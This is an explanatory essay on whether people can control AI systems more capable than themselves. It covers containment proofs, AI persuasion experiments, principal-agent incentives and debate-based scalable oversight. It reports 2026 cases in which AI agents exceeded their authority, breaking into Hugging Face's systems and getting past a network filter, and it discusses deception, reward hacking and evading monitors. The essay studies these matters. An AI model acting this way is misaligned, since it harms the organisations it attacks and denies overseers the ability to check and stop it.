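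This works only if every dangerous route passes through a barrier that the overseer controls. The weather doesn't look for a way around the heater, but a capable system might get around the barrier by persuading an employee to pay from another account, a disturbance the overseer hadn't counted. A single barrier is also harder to find for a system with many useful jobs, because each job gives it another way to affect the world.

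Ashby's law supports giving overseers enough effective responses, but it doesn't show that they have to be smarter than the system. A storm has vastly more possible states than a roof, yet the roof keeps out the rain. And an overseer much more intelligent than the system would still have no control over it if she had no way to intervene. Whether overseers have enough effective responses depends partly on how people design the system and its surroundings.

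### A proof about every possible program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the theory of computation. They ask whether a procedure could take any program and any input and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether running the program would harm people.

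Their proof uses the halting problem. In the 1930s, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof then has four steps:

1. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
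3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops, so the harm checker's verdict on it also reveals whether *T* stops.
4. This would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and take in information as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody could compute a strategy that stops it whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act.

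The proof concerns a checker that has to handle arbitrary programs. It doesn't rule out checking a particular program, especially one built to be checkable. For example, a program that only prints the numbers from one to ten will clearly stop. A checker can also avoid having to solve the halting problem by refusing to run any program it can't show to be safe, though it would then reject some harmless programs. Lean avoids a similar difficulty because it only checks proofs and doesn't have to find them.

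Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as train schedulers. But they argue that a machine capable of helping with epidemics or climate change couldn't be restricted in this way. They may be right, since today's large AI models are very hard to verify and nobody has shown how to build a superintelligence that isn't. But this is a claim about engineering that the proof doesn't establish. Engineers might be able to verify a simple program that limits the machine's access to the outside world, even if they couldn't verify the machine itself.

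People can do a lot without a general method, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Among very simple programs of a given size, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, about 40 programs with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The six-state case remains open, so the difficulty grows quickly even for tiny programs.

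The proof also doesn't depend on which party is more intelligent. It would apply to a superintelligent overseer who had to check any program a child might write. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs on connected computers without a formal guarantee of safety, and are confident, for practical purposes, that these programs won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but admit that they can't settle the question with computability theory.

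### Can AI persuade people better than experts can?

The third premise, on persuasion, is easier to test. Hinton told *60 Minutes* that AI systems would avoid being switched off because they would "be able to manipulate people" (Fortune, 2023). In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders who had strong incentives to win. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

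In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points further each group of persuaders moved opinion than the control conversations did.

| Persuaders | Experience or preparation | Extra shift in opinion |
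|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

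The AI models moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points, depending on the analysis. Among people who had opposed their assigned proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after practising against it and seeing what it would have written in their place, and their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

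In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These results support the third premise, but the AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' speed and limited its messages to about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more such claims tended to change more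 minds.

An overseer could therefore reduce this advantage by making the system write slowly and briefly, though that would also make it less useful. The experiment gave no evidence that the AI had found an argument no person could resist. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. An overseer who has to rely on a system's account of its own work might not notice when that account is false.

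But the participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about public policy or a small donation, with no particular reason to expect deception. An overseer whose job is to look for deception and who can consult colleagues or check the facts might be harder to persuade. The AI's effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. This fading would be little help to an overseer who had already approved something irreversible.

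### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

During 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what people had authorised. Whether these cases are early evidence for the argument depends on how the agents got past their limits. If an agent deceived attentive overseers who had sound safeguards, its ability would be the natural explanation. But a much less capable system might also have got through if somebody had left open a network connection that should have been closed.

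One test is to repair the fault and give the same agent the same task. If it can no longer exceed its authority, the safeguards were probably to blame. If it keeps finding new ways around competent repairs, the capability gap is a better explanation. None of these agents was a superintelligence, and developers could still discover what had happened and pause some of their work, so the cases don't show that people have lost the power to check and stop such systems.

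Better safeguards may not be a lasting answer, though. An agent that can try thousands of routes in an hour may find one that human testers missed, so a safeguard that was good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. An agent may also exceed its authority without any wish to escape, simply because the forbidden route is the quickest way to finish its task. Russell describes this kind of danger.

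## The case that control depends on aims and institutions

A machine that could outwit its overseers would escape their control only if it had a reason to and nothing else stopped it. Many people who reject Hinton's conclusion accept that machines may become better than people at prediction, deception and persuasion. They argue that engineers can choose a machine's aims, or that permissions, laws and rivals can restrain it, as they restrain clever people.

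### Clever staff and their bosses

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of this reply in a social media post. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he complained that the debate about existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance. The staff of politicians and business leaders are often smarter than their leader, he wrote, but the leader still makes the decisions and most of the staff don't want to replace him. LeCun thinks the drive to dominate evolved in social animals with hierarchies, such as baboons and wolves. He says orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He expected engineers to design AI to be like a brilliant employee with no wish to be the boss. Entrepreneur reports that he applied the same comparison to superintelligence at an Nvidia conference in 2025.

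The orangutans support part of his case, since they suggest that intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate. Similarly, Bostrom thought in 2003 that a superintelligence could have service to humanity as its highest goal and no desire to revolt, because a machine need not share human motives.

The example of staff who obey less clever bosses is less reassuring. An adviser who is cleverer than her minister can still lose her job, and the police would stop her if she tried to run the ministry herself. So whatever her ambitions, she obeys partly because of the institutions around her. Some subordinates take power anyway, as generals do in a coup. LeCun says that engineers will design AI to be unambitious, but this assumes they know how to do it.

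Russell warns that a system can do harm without having ambition. Egan writes in *Godfather of AI* that the computer scientist Ben Goertzel thought the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were just trying to complete their goals.

In a pair of letters to the Guardian, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*, Withers and Burt (2025) offered Hinton other counterexamples. Rachel Withers pointed to coronaviruses, which affect how people behave despite having no intelligence. But a virus doesn't control people, because it doesn't choose limits for them to stay within. George Burt's cases, slavery and political oppression, are better examples of control. Slaveholders used weapons, laws and patrols to control people as intelligent as themselves. This shows that organised force can work without superior intellect, but it is weak evidence about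 captives far more capable than their captors.

### Limiting what a capable system can do

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepts that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that aimed to wipe them out, but he denies that this makes such an aim likely. He also argues that agency, the ability to make plans and act on them, comes in degrees and will reach machines gradually, and that this slow progress will protect people from unfriendly machines. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there, and somebody switched it off after the contest. Developers have since built agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so people can no longer rely on the gap between knowing and acting that made Watson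 harmless.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather limit a capable system's power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, a difference Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge and technology. Russell could reply that greater intelligence is why people have this technology and gorillas don't. But if power comes through tools, overseers can try to decide which tools a machine gets.

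Narayanan and Kapoor think people could prevent a loss of control either by stopping a capable system from gaining dangerous power or by making sure that a powerful system doesn't act against them. Writers who fear superintelligence mostly have little hope for the first approach and work on the second, by trying to give the system good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on keeping systems from gaining dangerous power, and have little hope for the second approach.

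They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. Their methods come from engineering and computer security. Under the security principle of least privilege, for example, an AI bookkeeper might have permission to read the accounts but not to make payments. A circuit breaker would halt the system if it changed more than a set number of records. Auditors would test it before use and at intervals afterward, and its designers would make its changes reversible. An overseer could use these methods without being better at bookkeeping than the AI.

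Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well with minor ones. If a robot had orders to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Such trials would expose a machine that misunderstands people, but might miss one that understands them well enough to behave while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it.

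Events have somewhat weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, but the agents in 2026 broke into other organisations' systems while companies were still testing them. They also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI's success at raising donations in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues seems to count against this, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such tests because people often give to charity willingly. Their prediction may still be right, though it looks less certain than it did in 2025.

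They also say little about a system far more capable than its overseers, the case that worries Hinton most. This is because, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject scenarios of very fast progress and see no need to imagine a world further ahead than the one they have described. *AI is Not Normal Technology* finds some merit in their policies but calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong".

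### The right to decide

Even if a machine could predict the result of every decision better than people can, it might have no right to make those decisions. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) argues that greater capability shouldn't give a machine authority. A decision about software means weighing costs, risks and obligations, and the project's owners have to answer for it. Similarly, a surgeon knows far more than her patient about hip replacements, but the patient decides whether to have one. Gholinejad labels this view opinion, and his paper also promotes a tool he built.

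In Gholinejad's own model, reviewers can keep their authority to decide and still lose control of what agents do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers can read 100 changes to a program each day and catch 80 percent of the faulty ones they read, and that a tenth of all changes are faulty. If agents make 100 changes a day, reviewers catch eight of the ten faulty ones and two get through. If agents make 1,000, then 100 are faulty, but reviewers see only ten of those and catch eight, so 92 get through.

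Gholinejad proposes that people approve a project's underlying rules and decisions, which are few and change slowly, and that machines check every change to the project against them. People would then spend their time on choices they can understand. But a mechanical check can't detect when a rule is out of date.

### Aims that a machine would keep

Bostrom's 2003 paper argues that good aims would last. A rational agent judges its options by how well they serve the goals it has now. Replacing its highest goal would usually make it less likely to achieve that goal, so it has a reason not to. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about them, even if he knew he would be happier afterwards. By this argument, a friendly machine wouldn't decide to stop being friendly as it became more intelligent.

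Bostrom's argument applies to a machine with a definite and clearly identified highest goal. He thought people might not have one, and considered the argument a good reason to build machines that do. Developers today train language models rather than writing goals into them, so nobody can identify a model's highest goal or be sure that it has one. The argument also covers only deliberate changes, so a machine might still damage its aims by mistake while redesigning itself. Bad aims would last as well as good ones, so developers would have to get the aims right before the machine could resist correction.

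Bostrom thought a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to interfere with its highest goal. Even a friendly one would therefore be under human control only if its aims included letting people overrule it.

Hinton's exception to his own rule has the same difficulty. *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'* (Shibu, 2025) reports a speech in which Hinton called a mother and her baby "the only model" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The baby gets its way because its mother cares about it, not because it can outwit or overpower her. Hinton wants developers to make AI care about people in the same way.

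But a baby has little control in the sense used here. It can get its mother to feed it, but it can't stop her from taking it to be vaccinated. Adults would presumably want a machine that cared about them and also stopped when they said no. If a mother fails to care for her baby, relatives, doctors or a court can step in, but nobody could do that for people who depended on a single superintelligence.

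*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) is a mathematical model of what a weak overseer can do when an agent is willing to defer. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting more independently, the human can't be worse off as a result. The main condition is that whenever either party alone changes its behaviour, its own expected reward changes by the same amount as a single quantity they share. Another condition concerns the reward lost by asking.

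In one simulation, the agent had to cross a grid with patches of lava that weren't there when it was trained. The simulated human didn't know where the agent was going. When overseeing it, the human picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask when it came near lava, the human learned to oversee it there, and the agent completed its task without entering the lava.

In Overman and Bayati's model, a human overseer who knows much less than the agent can keep it safe if their incentives are properly linked. But the overseer can intervene only when the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer, and it means that an agent with the wrong incentives could stop asking.

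Nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence such aims reliably, or how to confirm that it has them. Hinton said in his speech that he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many different aims could produce good behaviour, so good behaviour isn't enough to confirm that a system has the right ones. Developers can also look inside a model, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on investment in methods for interpreting it.

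### Principals and agents

If people can't be sure of a machine's aims, they might still be able to ensure that it doesn't benefit from behaving badly. Economists study a similar problem, in which a principal hires an agent who knows more about the work than she does and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies their analysis to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

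A homeowner, for example, can't see the pipes that a plumber puts inside her walls. Suppose the plumber could save £2,000 by using bad pipes, and an inspector would find them one time in four. A fine of more than £8,000 would make cheating unprofitable on average, even if neither the homeowner nor the inspector could do the plumbing. In general, an agent that gains *g* by cheating, and has a probability *p* of being caught and paying a penalty *F*, loses on average when *p* × *F* is greater than *g*.

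But a more capable agent can lower *p*, the chance of detection. If the plumber became so good at hiding bad pipes that the inspector found them only one time in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed £200,000. Institutions can therefore make up for a capability gap only while they can detect some of the cheating and enforce the penalty.

The economist Robin Hanson used this research to answer Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had described a future in which AI systems seek influence until people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that this fear doesn't fit what economists know about agents. Agents can often extract extra benefit, called an agency rent, because their principals can't monitor them perfectly. Hanson saw no reason to expect smarter agents to extract so much that people would be worse off than without them. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the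 AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents betray their principals whenever they can get away with it. He thought Hanson was assuming that institutions or rivals could stop powerful AI systems from abusing their position.

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, 2020) reviews the economic research and finds that little of it transfers to AI. The models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, and their results are sensitive to their assumptions. They also measure the rents an agent can extract, but not what the agent does with them afterwards. AI systems might extract only ordinary rents and still accumulate enough wealth and influence over time to have more say in the future than people. So the economics is consistent with Christiano's fear but doesn't show that it is likely.

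Most of the models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought this would often be true of AI, because people would quickly notice if they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems and would stop using the systems. This holds only if people notice in time and are able to stop. One reader of their review suggested that the real "contract" with an AI is the motivation its developers give it, which no court needs to enforce. If so, control depends on instilling the right aims, and institutions are no longer a separate safeguard.

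A penalty also works only if the agent wants to avoid it. Fines deter plumbers because plumbers want money. Developers can retrain a model or switch it off, but the prospect will deter the model only if it prefers to avoid those outcomes, and a model with that preference would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. Courts can more easily penalise the company that built the model, which gives the company a reason to look for those mistakes.

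A penalty also cannot cover everything that might go wrong. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that human contracts usually omit some contingencies, and compares this to the difficulty of specifying what an AI should do. People who disagree about a gap in a contract can appeal to custom or a judge, but an AI system that simply maximises its reward will exploit a gap in its specification if doing so increases that reward.

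### How a novice chooses an expert

An overseer who can't judge a machine's advice might still be able to judge the adviser. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert himself. He compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. The novice can similarly look at the experts' track records, how they answer each other, whether other experts agree with them, and whether they have an interest in misleading him.

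A novice can use a track record to judge an expert if the novice can eventually see the results. Anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by looking up on the right day. Developers may be able to establish a track record more easily for an AI model than for a person, because they can give the model thousands of tasks whose answers they already know. But a good record on small tasks may not show how the model would behave if it could gain a lot by cheating, and a new model starts with no record of its own.

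Some of a technology's effects stay unclear even after they have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driverless cars with social media. When a driverless car causes an injury, people can usually trace it to the product, and the driverless-car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Institutions would therefore probably find it easier to control an AI that drives than one that gives political advice.

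Agreement among experts is useful only if they reached their views independently. A hundred followers who repeat their teacher's opinion add little evidence for it. Copies of an AI model are likely to share its faults, and models from different companies may share some too, because they learn from much of the same text. Shared faults also matter in debate, where AI advocates argue before a judge.

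A novice can often find out who is paying a human expert. Egan reports that Hinton applied this test to AI companies, telling CNN that they have a vested interest in saying AI won't go rogue. But nobody can look up the model's own interests, because those would be the aims its overseers are trying to discover. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement even when the experts are human.

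### The pauses of 2026

After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to keep training their systems. OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

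On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

People still had authority over these systems. Managers could order training to stop without being better hackers than the agents, because their companies controlled the computers it ran on. They also chose to stop it despite the commercial cost. This is good evidence that control can depend more on resources and institutions than on intellect.

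The companies were less successful at checking what their agents were doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). An agent got past the network filter in September, about three weeks after OpenAI had resumed its largest training run, so the first pause hadn't fixed every weakness.

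A system far beyond human ability might not leave its overseers the same chance to stop it, for example if it had copied itself to computers the company didn't control. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people might still manage to make AI care about them "because we're still in control". In his view, people have to get AI's aims right before they lose control of it.

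## The case that AI help lets a weaker overseer check a stronger system

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026, but needed about a week to discover that they had attacked Hugging Face. A more capable system would give people even more to check. Many AI researchers therefore treat the dispute over control as a single technical question of whether people can check a strong system's work using that system itself or another equally capable one.

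If AI help lets a weaker overseer check a stronger system, Hinton is wrong to compare a machine with a much less intelligent person who faces it alone. A person helped by a second machine is in a better position, because the first machine has to hide its faults from something as clever as itself. Even if the first machine is far more capable than the person at the whole task, the gap may be small on the one point the person has to decide.

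### What research organisations have said

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI agreed with the pessimists that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are, and that training methods that rely on human feedback therefore won't work for superintelligence. Its Superalignment team, set up that July, planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to have it work out how to make a superintelligence follow human intentions. Because people would struggle to judge some of this work, other AI systems would help them evaluate it. The team also planned to train badly behaved models on purpose, to see whether its methods caught them.

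OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but dissolved it within a year, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike complained publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety. The team's end is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether the idea works.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed much of the theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the goal as training extremely powerful models to behave as people want, even though their overseers are much more limited.

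The British government's AI Security Institute says in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that ways to contain an untrusted system, such as monitoring it and having people audit its actions, don't reliably work past a certain level of capability, because the job becomes too hard for human auditors. It expects people to need AI assistance when they supervise AI. Elsewhere, it describes the idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. The institute's alignment team chose this approach, called scalable oversight, as its initial focus, with the aim of training honest systems, according to Hilton (2025) in *UK AISI Alignment Team*. But the institute doesn't think scalable oversight is enough. Researchers would also have to make sure that a trained system's remaining errors don't form a pattern that could subvert what people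 want, and that an AI assistant does its best when it helps.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives governments a broader summary of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and the nations at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the series it belongs to. It came out in February 2026, five months before the break-ins. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the experts think people might lose control if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. They saw possible early signs of these abilities in current systems but didn't think those systems were very good at them. They disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control is.

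### Amplification, reward modelling and debate

In 2018 researchers proposed three ways of using AI to help people judge AI.

Paul Christiano and his colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. Suppose an accountant wants to know whether a large company can pay its debts. She splits the question into smaller ones, such as what the company owes this year and what its customers owe it, gives each to a copy of an AI model that can handle questions of that size, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and she repeats the process with copies of the new model, which can take on larger questions. She never has to judge an answer far beyond what she and her helpers could have put together.

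Leike and his colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI helpers assist a person in evaluating another AI system's work. If the task is to write a novel, she would need days to read each attempt, but she can easily judge whether a summary of one chapter is accurate. Developers therefore first train helpers to summarise the plot, follow the characters and check the grammar. She uses their reports to judge whole novels, and her judgements train the reward predictor for the system that writes them. Once trained, that system may be able to help her evaluate something even harder.

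Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another looks for faults in it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The author goes through the function line by line to show that it doesn't. The reviewer picks out one line that relies on shared code, and says that this code doesn't behave as the author claimed. The author cites the shared code's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can now decide the debate by looking up which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the change.

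### Is checking easier than doing?

All these methods assume that people can check a piece of work more easily than they could produce it. Factorising a number is the standard example. Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds, no matter who found the numbers or how. Any computer can almost instantly multiply two randomly chosen primes that are each hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product. RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

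DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself. No human player could have told it what move to make next, but a simple program can determine who won a finished game, and this was enough to train it.

Nobody can judge a contract so mechanically, because somebody has to decide what each clause means. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, so a lawyer would have to read every line. Reading a contract is still easier than writing one, but paying a lawyer to do it for every training example would cost too much.

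Research can be harder to check than it looks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a social science project. The agent could calculate results for hundreds of subgroups and then write a paper about the most surprising one. The calculations in the paper might all be correct, but a reader who saw only the paper couldn't tell that the agent had picked its result this way.

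An expert who can't do a task may still be able to rule out some wrong answers. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who doesn't know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't heart disease. They show how to use such verdicts to measure an AI system's accuracy. Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and a randomly chosen specialist says whether the answer is the one in her field. When she says no, she has ruled out one answer. If the system avoids the ruled-out answer in a share *q* of these cases, its estimated accuracy is

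(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four possible answers and a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90 percent of the time, this gives an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70 percent. An equally precise estimate requires nearly four times as many of these verdicts as known answers. The method also measures only how often the system is right, so a patient still wouldn't know whether to believe his own diagnosis.

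Checking may not be easier for long-range policy advice. Suppose a government asks a superintelligence how to reform pensions, and the main effects will take forty years to appear. The country can't try the reform many times and count the successes. Even after forty years, people may still disagree about its effects, as they do about the effects of social media. A debate could expose an arithmetic mistake or a misquoted study, but the dispute might come down to whether people in 2060 will choose to work longer, and the judge can't look up the answer to that. She can only decide which side sounds more plausible, so a system trained on her decisions would learn to sound plausible.

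So it isn't a general law that checking is easier than doing. Even in mathematics, nobody has proved that there are problems whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find, though most computer scientists believe there are.

### How a judge can check a million steps by reading 23 bits

When a task breaks down into steps a judge can check, the theory of debate gives surprisingly strong results. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read.

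They use a technique called cross-examination. The debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about a question whose answer is either 0 or 1. A known computation would settle it, but the judge has no time to carry it out. Each step combines two earlier values by a simple rule. For example, AND gives 1 only if both values are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. Alice writes out the result of every step. Bob either accepts her work or names one step whose result doesn't follow from the two values that went into it. The judge checks only that step.

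In a tiny example, the inputs are *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1. The correct answer is 1, but Alice wants the judge to believe it's 0.

| Step | Rule | Correct result | What Alice writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* AND *b* | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | *c* OR *d* | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (the answer) | step 1 AND step 2 | 1 | 0 |

Bob names step 2. The judge looks at *c*, *d* and Alice's result, sees that 0 OR 1 can't be 0, and decides for Bob. Alice's result for step 3 is wrong too, but it follows from what she wrote for steps 1 and 2, so Bob would lose if he named that one.

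Alice can put her error at any step, but a wrong answer requires at least one error, because her answer would be right if every step followed from the values before it. If she is honest and makes no mistakes, Bob has no bad step to name.

Now suppose the computation has 2²⁰ steps, which is 1,048,576. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and Bob needs 20 of them to say which step he means, because each bit halves the number of steps that remain. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that step, and the two values that went into it. That makes 20 + 1 + 2 = 23 bits. In general, for a computation with *s* steps, the judge has to read at most

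log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

| Steps in the computation | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|
| 1,024 (2¹⁰) | 13 |
| About a million (2²⁰) | 23 |
| About a billion (2³⁰) | 33 |
| About a trillion (2⁴⁰) | 43 |

Doubling the length of a computation adds only one bit to the judge's work. Alice and Bob's work grows much more, because Alice has to write out all the steps and Bob has to search them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove which problems a judge can settle this cheaply, meaning that the number of bits she reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They are the problems in a class called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. There's no limit on how long the computer takes. (The "/poly" means that it may also get some extra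 information, of limited length, that is the same for all questions of a given length.)

A computer with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ different states, more than a million trillion trillion, before it has to repeat one. No one could write out so many steps, so the debaters narrow down where they disagree. Alice says what the computer's memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half he thinks is wrong, Alice says what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they have reached a single step, which the judge can check to decide who is right about a computation she could never have carried out herself.

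### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the judge is always right about a single step. The proof models the judge as a fixed program, which can't be tired, careless or biased. The proof also requires everyone to agree in advance on what the computation is, and there is no such computation for deciding whether a pension reform will work.

It also assumes that the debaters are evenly matched, since both have unlimited computing power. If Alice were much more capable than Bob, she might hide an error where he wouldn't find it, and the judge would accept a false answer. Developers can make the debaters roughly equal by having a model debate a copy of itself. But copies tend to share faults, so Bob might miss the errors that Alice doesn't know she's making.

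Finally, Bob has to be able to locate the error. A debater with unlimited computing power always can, but a real one may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power among their open problems, along with whether debates between real language models would save the judge as much time as the theory predicts.

### Flaws that neither side can find

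In 2020, the AI researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments on debate. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many parts, and one part must be wrong, but neither debater can tell which.

The standard example is again about factors. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root, where the smaller factor must be, into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she's wrong, because a quick test shows whether a number is prime without finding its factors. But the rules require him to name the bad range, which means finding the factor, and nobody knows how to do that fast enough. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones, and he has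 to guess again. After six rounds, the chance that all his guesses were right is one in a million.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can make the argument with almost no effort. An equally capable honest opponent will nearly always lose.

Factorising is therefore both the best and worst case for checking, depending on what Alice claims. If she says a number isn't prime, she can show its factors for the judge to multiply, but a debate in this form can't expose her if she falsely says the number is prime.

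The same thing could happen with arguments in ordinary language. An economist might be sure that a 300-page forecast is wrong, because it predicts an impossible rate of growth, but be unable to find the page with the mistake. If she has to name the page to win, she will lose.

### Making Alice write everything out

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem with a method called doubly-efficient debate. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob can then check them one by one until he finds the bad one. Even if Alice has unlimited computing power, Bob doesn't need much more than it would take to solve the task honestly.

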